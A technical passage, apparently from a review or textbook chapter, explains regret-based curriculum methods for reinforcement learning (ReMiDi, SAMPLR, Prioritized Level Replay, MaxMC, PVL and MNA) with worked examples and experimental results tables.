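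In the maze test, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes with a hidden goal, where the student scored +1 for choosing the right arm and −1 for the wrong one. The rest were ordinary mazes. A student choosing arms at random has a regret of 1 in the T-mazes, while regret in an ordinary maze is always lower. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its students did poorly on a standard set of unseen mazes, while ReMiDi's students did better. In a variant, the teacher could blindfold the student by replacing its observations with zeros. Robust PLR then trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, but its students still learned to solve many of the test mazes despite this stagnation.

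A game with 64 levers, one of them correct, gave a clearer result. When the student could see which lever was correct, the reward was +1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. When it could not, the rewards were +10 and −10. Guessing then gave a regret of about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the correct lever was visible. Students trained with ReMiDi and with robust PLR both found a hidden lever about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate. When the correct lever was visible, ReMiDi's students always pulled it, while robust PLR's students failed because they had hardly ever trained on such levels.

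The last test used four simulated robot bodies. In some levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its actions. In others, it had to guess a hidden correct action, with a reward of +10,000 for a correct guess and −10,000 for a wrong one. The exact best return was not available, so Beukman and colleagues used the return of a policy trained without distortions in its place. The table gives the average returns for undistorted walking over ten training runs.

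| Body | Robust PLR | Worst-case teacher | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These are large differences, but Beukman and colleagues designed the levels to produce irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, in some of which one policy can do well on every level. The usual estimates of regret are also too inaccurate to consistently identify levels with irreducible regret, so better estimates could make stagnation worse.

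ReMiDi could also require a lot of training in theory, because each stage must reach a new equilibrium and there could be as many stages as levels. In practice, Beukman and colleagues used two to four stages of fixed length. The method also requires checking whether an earlier level could have produced a given sequence of observations. In a deterministic simulator, the designer can check this exactly by replaying the student's actions. In a random simulator, the designer would have to make the random seed part of the level or train a model to predict what the earlier levels produce.

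### When a curriculum distorts the odds

A teacher can also mislead the student about how common something is. Suppose a student can cross a river by an old bridge or take a detour. The bridge is sound 90% of the time, but the student cannot tell by looking. Crossing earns 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it collapses, and the detour always earns 0.5. A student that knows the odds should always cross, which earns 0.9 on average.

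If a regret-maximising teacher decides whether the bridge is sound, it shows rotten bridges to a student that always crosses and sound bridges to one that always takes the detour. The student's regret is 0.5 in both cases. The teacher and student are in equilibrium only when the teacher shows each kind of bridge half the time and the student crosses half the time. Crossing then earns 0.5 on average in training, the same as the detour. At the true odds, this student would average 0.7, which is 0.2 less than it could have earned.

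The distortion also affects how the student interprets evidence. Suppose 20% of sound bridges creak and 80% of rotten ones do. By Bayes' rule, a creaking bridge has a 0.69 probability of being sound at the true odds, but only 0.2 if half of all bridges are rotten. A student trained on an even split would learn to avoid creaking bridges, although most of them are sound.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) named this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their example is a self-driving car that trains on so many icy roads that it drives slowly in fair weather. They show that changing how often a hidden fact is true does no harm once the student can work out the fact from what it has seen, provided the curriculum includes every possible case. Otherwise, the change does harm when it is large enough to alter the best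 action. For the bridge without creaks, this happens once fewer than half of the training bridges are sound.

### Training on the true odds

The simplest correction is to draw the hidden fact at its true rate and let the teacher choose everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. Its drawback is that rare conditions stay rare in training, so the student gets little practice with them. Their method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher choose the hidden facts as well, but corrects what the student learns from them:

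1. The teacher picks a stored level, including its hidden facts, and the student begins to play it.
2. At each step, the program calculates how likely each possible value of the hidden facts is, given the true odds and everything the student has seen so far.
3. It draws one value at random according to those probabilities and sets up a copy of the simulator to match.
4. It carries out the student's action in the copy, then trains the student on the resulting reward and next state. The teacher's regret estimate uses the same results.

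If the teacher picks a rotten bridge and the bridge creaks, the copy contains a sound bridge with probability 0.69. The student therefore correctly learns that crossing a creaking bridge earns 0.69 on average. It also gets more practice with creaking bridges, since bridges creak in 50% of episodes under the even split, compared with 26% at the true odds.

Jiang and colleagues first tested the problem in a game where the student kicks its way through up to eight locked rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70% of levels and worth 3, while a correct banana was worth 10. Always choosing the banana therefore earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR switched rapidly between levels that favoured the apple and levels that favoured the banana, and its students did worst. Domain randomisation used the true odds but did not help the student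 get through the rooms, and its average return levelled off at around 1.0. Students trained using robust PLR with naive grounding got through more rooms and learned to choose the banana. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding here, because which fruit is correct affects only the final reward.

The second test was a car-racing game with invisible patches of black ice, where the car could neither brake nor accelerate. In the true distribution, ice covered about 6% of track tiles on average. The table shows returns on unseen Formula 1 tracks, averaged over ten training runs.

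| Ice on test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did no better than naive grounding at the true ice rate, so its advantage is in rare conditions. Robust PLR made the opposite error from the overcautious car in the example, showing its students less ice than domain randomisation did. This is probably because clear tracks allow higher returns, which leaves more room for regret.

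SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to an exact state, as well as the true distribution of the hidden facts or a good estimate of it. The racing experiment used the true distribution and calculated the probabilities exactly, so its results do not show how well the method works when either contains errors. The need for a distribution is also a problem for UED, which exists largely because designers do not know what the student will encounter. It is easier to meet when the unknowns are limited to a few facts with good records, such as how often roads freeze.

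*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) offers a correction that does not require knowing the odds. It uses a version of the box-pushing game Sokoban in which a hidden variable determines both the colour of the box and the reward. Pushing the box to the goal earns +10 when it is yellow, a quarter of the time, and −10 when it is blue. If the teacher paints the box yellow to make the task easier, the hidden variable still varies, so pushing a yellow box now earns −5 on average and the student learns never to push. Four curriculum methods, including PLR, failed in this way. The correction uses a diagram of which variables affect which to work out what the teacher can safely change. In this game, the teacher can change the starting positions but not the colour. With this restriction, all four methods succeeded. However, the designer needs to know the causal structure,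 and the teacher gives up control of the variables that are not safe to change.

Correcting the odds does not cure stagnation. Beukman and colleagues point out that SAMPLR assumes the curriculum continues to include every kind of level that can occur in reality, and a stagnating teacher drops some of them. ReMiDi, in turn, does not correct the odds. In the bridge example, it would keep the student crossing half the time and move on to other levels.

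### High regret, reducible regret and fast learning

The student can't always improve on a high-regret level, and even where it can, it may learn slowly, though the case for regret as a score often assumes otherwise. The two corridors together have a regret of 0.5, none of it reducible. The key level has a regret of 0.98, all reducible, but the student needs about fifty attempts to get one success to learn from. It may learn much faster on the half-solved level, which has only about half the regret. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* also warns that some high-regret levels may not help the student learn at all. Yuan and colleagues describe a shift in UED research during 2024 and 2025, from how to generate levels towards whether the scores reflect actual learning progress.

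Fast learning is not a sufficient test either. A student that trains only on the left-goal corridor quickly learns to turn left, and its regret there falls from 0.5 to 0 while its regret on the right-goal corridor rises from 0.5 to 1. A teacher that rewarded improvement on each level separately could switch between the two corridors indefinitely, and the student would keep learning without getting better overall.

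## Estimating regret from the agent's own episodes

PAIRED trains a second student to estimate regret, and the estimate is poor while both students are weak. Using the student's own episodes takes less compute, because PPO already computes an advantage for every step. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) used these advantages to decide which levels a student should play again.

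### How Prioritized Level Replay works

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) does not design levels. It only needs a generator that turns an identifier, such as a random seed, into a level, and that produces the same level whenever it gets the same identifier. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program decides at random whether the next episode will use a new level or a stored one.
2. It draws a new level from the generator, or a stored level from the level buffer using the formula below.
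3. The student plays the level, and the program computes a score from that single episode.
4. For a stored level, the new score replaces the old one. A new level enters the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, it displaces the level with the lowest replay probability, but only if its own score is higher than that level's.
5. The student trains on the episode, whether the level was new or stored.

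The original score is the absolute value loss, which is the average size of the advantages over the T steps of the episode:

absolute value loss = (1/T) Σₜ |Âₜ|

Jiang and colleagues justify this score for tasks where rewards are rare. Advantages shrink towards zero on levels the student always solves or always fails, but stay large on levels it has begun to solve, though not yet reliably. Replaying the highest-scoring levels should therefore keep the student near the limit of its ability.

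The probability of replaying level i combines its score with the time since the student last played it:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

Here rankᵢ is the level's position in the buffer, sorted from highest score to lowest, c is the number of episodes so far, and Cᵢ is the episode in which the student last played the level. The second term accounts for staleness, because a level's score describes the student as it was when it last played that level, so old scores need refreshing. β controls how strongly the teacher prefers the top ranks, and ρ controls how much staleness counts.

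Suppose the buffer holds three levels, and the student last played the first-, second- and third-ranked levels 1, 2 and 7 episodes ago. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.1, their replay probabilities are 50%, 27% and 23%. Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their main experiments, which gives the top level 1,024 times the score-based weight of the second. The teacher then replays the other levels mostly because of the staleness term. The experiments showed gains only when the teacher used both terms.

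### The first results

Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. Students trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and then played 100 unseen levels. With the average return under uniform sampling set to 100%, PLR reached 128.3%. UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the game images during training, reached 129.8% alone and 176.4% combined with PLR. Choosing levels by the recent slope of the student's returns gave 103.0%.

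PLR's gains were statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games, but they were uneven. BigFish alone, where the return rose from 3.7 to 10.9, accounts for over two-fifths of the average improvement. The average gain in the other 15 games was about 17%, and Maze did not improve. Other scores, such as the student's uncertainty about which action to take, helped in some games but had no effect or did harm in others.

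In gridworld mazes with several grades of difficulty, PLR moved towards harder levels over time, although the teacher had no access to the grades. In one of these environments, a student trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on unseen levels than one trained on levels drawn uniformly from all of the roughly four billion available. But PLR took around 4,000 policy updates to find a useful curriculum there, and the comparison used only three training runs.

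### Why training on less data can help

The original PLR had no guarantee like PAIRED's. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues supplied one by making the score an estimate of regret and training the student only on replayed levels. In this robust version, the student still plays each new level so that the program can score it, but the program then discards the episode without updating the policy.

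Their argument treats the original PLR as a game with two teachers. One maximises regret and supplies a share q of the training episodes, while the other supplies the rest at random. If training reaches an equilibrium and all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then:

student's largest regret ≤ smallest achievable largest regret + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q)

If returns are between 0 and 1 and half the training is on random levels, the last term is 1. Regret can't exceed 1 with returns in that range, so the bound guarantees nothing. When q = 1, the last term is zero and the student has a minimax regret policy.

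The paper includes a counterexample in which random levels do raise the student's regret. One version of it has 100 levels and four policies, with these returns:

| | Level A | Level B | Each of the other 98 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Policy 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A student that chooses between policies 1 and 2 at random has a regret of 0.5 on levels A and B and 0.3 on the others. No mixture of policies has a lower maximum regret. But if half the training episodes come from random levels and the regret-maximising teacher splits the other half between A and B, policies 3 and 4 earn 0.30 on average and policies 1 and 2 earn about 0.26. The student therefore switches to policies 3 and 4, and its regret on A and B rises to 0.7. Without the random episodes, policies 1 and 2 would earn 0.5 and policies 3 and 4 would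 earn 0.3, so the student would switch back.

The guarantee, like PAIRED's, depends on training reaching an equilibrium, which nothing ensures. It also assumes that the teacher can find the levels with the highest regret, but robust PLR can only choose among levels that the generator produces. Rutherford and colleagues point out that, because robust PLR discards episodes, it needs twice as many environment steps as the original for the same number of policy updates when half the episodes are replays.

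### Positive value loss and MaxMC

Absolute value loss does not estimate regret, because it contains no estimate of the best achievable return. A student that does much worse than predicted raises the score as much as one that does much better. Jiang and colleagues warn that in the long run this can favour policies with widely varying results, and they propose two replacements.

Positive value loss (PVL) keeps only the positive advantages:

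PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Âₜ, 0)

When a step turns out better than predicted, PVL uses the improved result as the best achievable return and the prediction as the student's usual return. When a step turns out worse, PVL uses the prediction as the best achievable return and counts the regret as 0. The estimate therefore depends on what the current student does, and it doesn't reflect better routes that the student never finds.

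Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return the student has obtained on the level at any point in training, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

A good result from much earlier in training still counts, even if the current policy can't repeat it. In tasks with rewards throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues use only the first prediction and compute R_max − V(s₀). Later predictions cover only the rewards still to come, so subtracting them from the return of a whole episode would exaggerate the regret.

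All three scores remain in use. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists them among the options for choosing training scenarios. They have worked mainly for sorting existing levels. Mead and colleagues got poor results from PVL and MaxMC when they trained a generator to maximise them directly.

### The scores on the five example levels

The five example levels show how these scores differ from true regret. The figures below are an illustration, not a published result. They assume that the value function predicts the same return v at every step of the episode, and that γ and λ are both 1. Every advantage in a successful episode is then 1 − v, and every advantage in a failed one is −v. With success rate p, the average scores are:

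- absolute value loss: p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v
- PVL: p(1 − v)
- MaxMC: −v before the first success on the level, and 1 − v afterwards

If the prediction is accurate, v equals p. PVL becomes p(1 − p), and absolute value loss is exactly twice that.

| Level | True regret | Absolute value loss | PVL | MaxMC before first success | MaxMC after first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
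| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Key | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

PVL ranks the half-solved level far above the key level, even though the key level has higher true regret. PVL is highest at p = 0.5 and falls towards 0 as successes become rare. MaxMC equals the true regret on the key level, but only after the student has succeeded there once. Before then, MaxMC gives the key level a slightly lower score than the impossible one.

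The teacher usually decides whether to keep a new level in the buffer after one episode, and the student fails that episode on the key level 98% of the time. Once the buffer is full of better-scoring levels, the teacher discards the key level. In a large level space, the generator may never produce it again.

If the student succeeds in that first episode, both scores are 0.98 and the level enters the buffer near the top. The next attempt will probably fail. The program computes PVL from the latest episode alone, so PVL then falls to 0 and the level drops to the bottom of the ranking. MaxMC stays at about 0.98 until the student's predictions improve, so the teacher keeps returning to the level and the student has a chance to make the fifty or so attempts it needs for each further success.

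Both PVL and MaxMC overestimate regret on the coin-flip level. Its true regret is 0, but its scores are the same as those of the half-solved level. PVL stays at 0.25 because half of all episodes beat the prediction by luck. After a single lucky win, MaxMC is calculated as if the student could win every time. The half-solved level's scores fall as the student masters it, but no amount of training lowers the coin-flip level's scores.

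This problem does not arise in a maze where the same actions always produce the same result, since the student could then repeat the best return so far. *AutoDIME* (2022) demonstrates the problem in a maze with ramps, where a random draw decided whether an episode gave double the usual reward or none. A teacher that sought large errors in the student's value predictions chose only easy mazes throughout training, because the student reached the goal more often in them and every step beside the goal added an error that learning could not remove. A teacher that relied on disagreement between value functions moved on to hard mazes. Samvelyan (2024) likewise warns in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that poor regret estimates can overemphasise tasks on which the agent fails because of randomness.

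PVL also depends on λ. If λ is 0.95, as in the maze experiments below, and the prediction is still constant, the surprise of reaching the goal counts for less at earlier steps. A success after 10 steps has about 80% of the PVL it would have at λ = 1, and a success after 100 steps has about 20%. PVL would therefore be higher for short mazes than for long ones with the same success rate. An inaccurate value function distorts all of these scores further.

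### Results for robust PLR

Jiang and colleagues tested robust PLR on mazes with MaxMC and on a car-racing game with PVL, the scores that worked best in their tuning runs. The mazes had up to 25 wall blocks, and students trained for 250 million steps before trying eight types of unseen maze. The racing students trained on randomly generated tracks for 5 million steps and then drove on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average returns over ten training runs. REPAIRED is a version of PAIRED that gives each of the two students a replay buffer.

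| Teacher | Test mazes | Formula 1 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR's students had made half as many policy updates as PLR's. When Jiang and colleagues trained the maze students for 500 million steps, which equalised the updates, robust PLR reached 0.7. The racing result is the clearest evidence that less training data can help, since robust PLR had a large and highly significant advantage even with half the updates. It does not confirm the equilibrium argument, because random tracks may simply teach the student less than selected ones.

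The maze results also depended on how many blocks the generator could place. With up to 50 blocks instead of 25, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze after 500 million steps, and domain randomisation did better than PAIRED. Random mazes with that many blocks had enough structure to train a capable student. This also weakens the original case for PAIRED, because Dennis and colleagues had given PAIRED up to 50 blocks but domain randomisation only 25, as Jiang and colleagues note.

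Replay also took longer to run than domain randomisation. On the same type of graphics processor, 250 million steps in the mazes took about 40 hours with domain randomisation, 100 hours with either version of PLR and 160 hours with PAIRED.

Robust PLR became a standard baseline. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which introduced ACCEL, a method that edits stored levels, reports an overall success rate below 80% for robust PLR on its test mazes. It attributes robust PLR's limits to random search, which becomes less likely to find useful levels as the level space grows and the student improves.

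### Replay at larger scale

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team used a modified robust PLR on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, acted in a simulated 3D world where each task combined a landscape with a goal and a set of rules, some hidden. It had several trials at each task and had to work out the hidden rules from what happened. The pool held 25 billion tasks, and the main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, which took about four weeks on 64 Google TPU chips.

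The teacher kept an archive of only 1,000 tasks. It selected a stored task for training with probability 0.2, and otherwise tested a new one for the archive. Each task's score was the average size of the one-step temporal-difference error, which is absolute value loss with λ = 0. The team counted only errors from the last trial, because large errors in earlier trials could mean that the agent was still exploring.

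They compared this teacher with uniform sampling and with a filter that admitted a task only if, among other conditions, the agent's results differed enough from those of a policy that did nothing. PLR and the filter both achieved much higher median scores on unseen tasks than uniform sampling, and PLR did best, especially when the agent had many trials. Each comparison used a single training run, although the team had found little variation between runs. The result supports replaying tasks with large prediction errors, but it is not direct evidence for PVL or MaxMC, which AdA did not use.

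The replay formula has changed little since 2020. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to sample from its buffer, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) adapts it for training without a value function. The Avalon-M1 teacher compares several attempts at the same task instead of comparing each result with a prediction. A task scores 0 if all the attempts earn the same reward, as they would on the mastered and impossible levels. Avalon-M1 also favors top ranks much less than the Procgen experiments did, giving the highest-scoring task only twice the score-based weight of the second.

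## Whether the estimates measure regret

Replaying levels with high PVL or MaxMC scores often trains better students than domain randomisation does, but that does not prove the scores measure regret, because a rough score might help just by filtering out some of the useless levels. Rutherford and colleagues checked the scores more directly by comparing each level's score with how often a trained agent solved it.

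### The audit

They used JaxNav, a simulated navigation task they had built, in which a wheeled robot half a metre wide drives to a goal on an 11 × 11 metre map. The robot receives the direction of the goal, its own speed and readings from a laser scanner with a range of 6 metres. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 4, and a collision brings a penalty of 4. Smaller rewards and penalties encourage the robot to make progress, keep clear of walls and finish quickly.

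The agent came from the most successful training run of PLR with MaxMC. The audit had three steps:

1. Run the agent on random levels and collect 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate.
2. Run the agent on each of these levels again, for 512 time steps in ten parallel copies, and average the results.
3. Compute the correlation r between each score and the success rate, where 1 is a perfect rising straight line and 0 means no linear relationship.

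The bins were needed because a random sample contains few levels that an agent solves only some of the time. The table gives the coefficients from the published version of Rutherford and colleagues' paper, which also compares the scores with the agent's average return.

| Score | Correlation with success rate | Correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMC | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| PVL | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Absolute value loss | 0.07 | 0.07 |

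The correlation between MaxMC and success rate is stronger than "slight", the paper's word for it. The coefficient is 0.61, which means that a linear fit on success rate accounts for about 37% of the variation in MaxMC. For PVL the figure is 26%. Rutherford and colleagues add on their project page that both scores are highest on levels the agent solves perfectly.

Among solvable levels, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a good estimate of regret should show the opposite pattern, a negative correlation. The audit did not compare the scores with regret, and the lowest bin may have included impossible levels, where regret is 0. But impossible levels cannot explain why the scores are highest on levels the agent has mastered.

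Rutherford and colleagues were mainly interested in learnability, p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent solves a level half the time. They give no coefficients for it, but report no correlation between MaxMC and learnability and a weak one for PVL, with so much scatter that mastered levels rank alongside half-solved ones. The even bins partly explain the MaxMC result. Learnability is symmetric around p = 0.5, so across even bins, a score that rose linearly with the success rate would have no correlation with learnability.

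This scatter analysis covers one agent in one domain. Rutherford and colleagues also examined the level buffers that several teachers built, averaging over all of training and over three runs per method. They included ACCEL, which edits stored levels, with both scores.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
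| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |

The buffers held easier levels than the random sample and hardly any partly solved ones. The comparison is rough, because the random sample was scored with a student trained by another method. Training on a level also raises the student's success rate on it, so any buffer will contain some levels the student has recently mastered. With a reliable score, those levels would then score lower and be replaced by others. But the median success rate in all four buffers was 95% or more.

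### How value errors favour mastered levels

Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause. A robot that sees only its surroundings cannot predict well whether it will reach the goal, and both PVL and MaxMC depend on that prediction. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but the five example levels show that it would produce the pattern they found.

Suppose the student cannot tell the five levels apart and predicts a return of 0.5 on all of them. As before, the prediction stays the same throughout each episode, and γ and λ are both 1. PVL is p(1 − v) for a prediction v, so here it is 0.5p. The table compares this with PVL under accurate predictions and also lists the other two scores.

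| Level | True regret | PVL, accurate predictions | PVL, stuck at 0.5 | MaxMC after first success, stuck at 0.5 | Absolute value loss, stuck at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Key | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mastered level now has the highest PVL of the five, because the student succeeds there every time and its prediction stays too low. Absolute value loss is the same on every level, since the prediction is off by the same amount whether the student succeeds or fails. This fits the metric's near-zero correlation in the audit. MaxMC is 0.5 on every level the student has solved at least once and −0.5 on the rest. After a few attempts, the student is likely to have solved an easy level and unlikely to have solved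 a hard one, so MaxMC also tends to rise with the success rate.

PVL can misrank levels even when the predictions are better than these. If they ran from 0.25 on levels the student never solves to 0.75 on levels it always solves, the mastered and half-solved levels would both score 0.25. With any narrower range around 0.5, the mastered level would score higher than the half-solved one.

A larger network or longer training may not fix this. When an easy level and a hard one look identical from the starting position, the most accurate prediction the student can make is an average over the two. That average is too low for the easy level and too high for the hard one, so PVL overrates the easy level even when the value function is as accurate as the observations allow.

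Researchers knew about part of the problem before the audit. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) calls PVL "highly biased" because its targets depend on the student's current policy, and presents MaxMC as a partial remedy. But MaxMC still subtracts the student's predictions, so predictions that are 0.3 too low throughout an episode make the score 0.3 too high.

### The oracle test

If the scores do not track regret, the disappointing results of some UED methods could be due to poor estimates or to regret itself being a poor criterion for choosing levels. To separate these explanations, Rutherford and colleagues gave a teacher information that is normally unavailable. Their "Perfect Regret" teacher sampled only solvable JaxNav levels and scored each one as 1 − p, where p is the current student's measured success rate on that level. This score is the exact regret when the best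 policy always reaches the goal and only success counts. JaxNav also rewards speed and safe driving, so the score is a close approximation in that environment.

Rutherford and colleagues propose a method called Sampling For Learnability, which picks levels by p(1 − p). The teacher used the same procedure except for its score and its restriction to solvable levels. The researchers tested the students on 10,000 random solvable levels and on a set of hand-designed maps. Perfect Regret was the only method to match Sampling For Learnability both on the hand-designed maps and on each student's own worst levels. The table shows how many of the 10,000 levels each method's students solved less than 90% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. Its counts are added up from the paper's level-by-level comparisons.

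| Teacher | Levels solved less than 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| Perfect Regret | 165 |
| Sampling For Learnability | 203 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 375 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 541 |
| Domain randomisation | 614 |

All the methods solved the great majority of levels and differed only in the last few per cent, where PLR left more than twice as many unreliable levels as Perfect Regret. Regret therefore seems to be a good basis for choosing levels in this domain, at least when the teacher can measure it. The result does not test the equilibrium guarantee or show that regret is better than learnability.

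Rutherford and colleagues also tried 1 − p without restricting the teacher to solvable levels, and report that it did badly because the teacher prioritised impossible ones. Among the five example levels, the impossible level scores 1, just above the key level at 0.98, so the ranking is the same as a worst-case teacher's. A teacher that replaces the best achievable return with 1 everywhere loses regret's protection against impossible levels and needs a separate check that each level can be solved. In JaxNav, the check is whether the robot can reach the goal.

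When Rutherford and colleagues replaced only the MaxMC score in PLR and ACCEL with learnability, the students became more robust. This also supports the conclusion that the scores were the problem.

### Maximised Negative Advantage

The oracle is a diagnostic tool, because most designers cannot tell which levels are solvable. Mead and colleagues looked for a better estimate that a teacher could compute from ordinary episodes. They presented their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and posted the paper online in January 2026.

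One objection to the older scores, PVL and MaxMC, is that they are poorly suited to hard levels. PVL counts only the steps where the student did better than predicted, but students usually do worse than predicted on hard levels. MaxMC needs at least one good result, which a hard level rarely provides. MNA instead identifies moments when the student was in a promising position and then lost it.

The argument starts from a lower bound on regret. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so that repeating the same actions always leads to the same place, and suppose that the value function V is exact. The student could repeat its first t actions and then carry on with its current policy, which would earn the rewards collected up to that point plus the discounted value of the state it had reached. The best policy must do at least as well as this for every t:

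U_θ(π*_θ) ≥ max over t of [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ)]

Subtracting V(s₀), the student's own expected return, from the right-hand side gives a lower bound on its regret.

For example, a student might enter a maze with a locked door and predict a return of 0.1. It picks up the key by accident, and its prediction rises to 0.6, but it then wanders off and runs out of time. With no discounting, its regret is at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, because it could repeat its route to the key and then succeed 60% of the time. But if λ = 1, the episode's PVL is 0 because the final return of 0 is below every prediction.

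A learned value function is not exact, and the maximum will tend to pick out its most optimistic mistakes. Mead and colleagues therefore compute the estimate over windows of different lengths. Write Eₜ(k) for the rewards collected in the k steps after time t, plus the discounted prediction at the end of them:

Eₜ(k) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

The estimate for a window of n steps is the best of these values minus the last one:

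Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = max(Eₜ(0), …, Eₜ(n)) − Eₜ(n)

A short window has fewer predictions in it, so the maximum is less likely to be an overestimate, but it may miss opportunities that lie further ahead. The last value, Eₜ(n), stands for what the student actually achieves. In a long window it depends more on real rewards and less on the learned prediction, at the cost of varying more with luck. Mead and colleagues balance these effects by averaging over all window lengths, using the same kind of weighting as generalized advantage estimation, and then over the steps of the episode:

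MNA before the solvability rule = (1/T) Σₜ (1 − λ) Σₙ λⁿ Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾

They found that averaging over the episode worked better than scoring only the first state. In the locked-door example, a window covering the whole failed episode gives 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. If the student had then reached the goal for a reward of 1, the last value would also have been the best, and the same window would have given 0. With these adjustments, MNA estimates regret but is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on it.

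### Impossible levels and the zero-score rule

In the five-level calculation, again with a constant prediction v and with γ and λ equal to 1, the MNA score is 0 after a success and v after a failure, so the average is (1 − p)v. Holding the prediction constant leaves out the changes within an episode that MNA was designed to use.

| Level | True regret | Accurate predictions | Stuck at 0.5 | Stuck at 0.5, with the zero-score rule |
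|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Key | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 until first solved, then 0.49 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With accurate predictions, MNA and PVL both equal p(1 − p), so in this simple case neither is a better measure of regret. They differ when the predictions are poor. A value function stuck at 0.5 raises PVL on the mastered level and MNA on the hard ones. With that value function, MNA is exactly half the true regret on the mastered, half-solved and key levels.

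The same error gives the impossible level the highest score, 0.5. The student expects to succeed half the time and always fails, so it looks as if a better policy could have succeeded. Predictions that change during the episode can make this error worse. If the student's prediction jumps to 0.9 when it comes near a walled-in goal, 0.9 counts in the lower-bound argument as a return that a better policy could achieve, although the highest achievable return is 0.

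PVL and MaxMC largely avoid this problem because a level gets a high score only if the student has achieved good results on it. Mead and colleagues point out that this is also why the two scores favour levels the student already solves. A score based on failures can be high for impossible levels, so it needs some other way to exclude them. Mead and colleagues consider an exact check to require too much computation in many complex environments, so they instead set a level's MNA to 0 if the student has never solved it.

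This rule removes the impossible level, but it can also discard hard, solvable levels. The key level scores 0 until the student first solves it, and the student would need about 35 attempts to have an even chance of doing so. MNA therefore helps the teacher identify a hard level once the student has solved it, but it doesn't help the student find that first solution.

The rule doesn't help with the coin-flip level either, because the student sometimes solves it, and the lower bound holds only in deterministic environments.

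Rutherford and colleagues had tried a similar rule with their own approximation of regret, scoring levels as 1 − p but giving 0 to any level with no successes. The rule did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid, a gridworld where each task combines a goal with its own set of rules. One possible reason is that the score is highest on levels where the student rarely succeeds, which give it very little to learn from.

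### Results on 13 × 13 mazes

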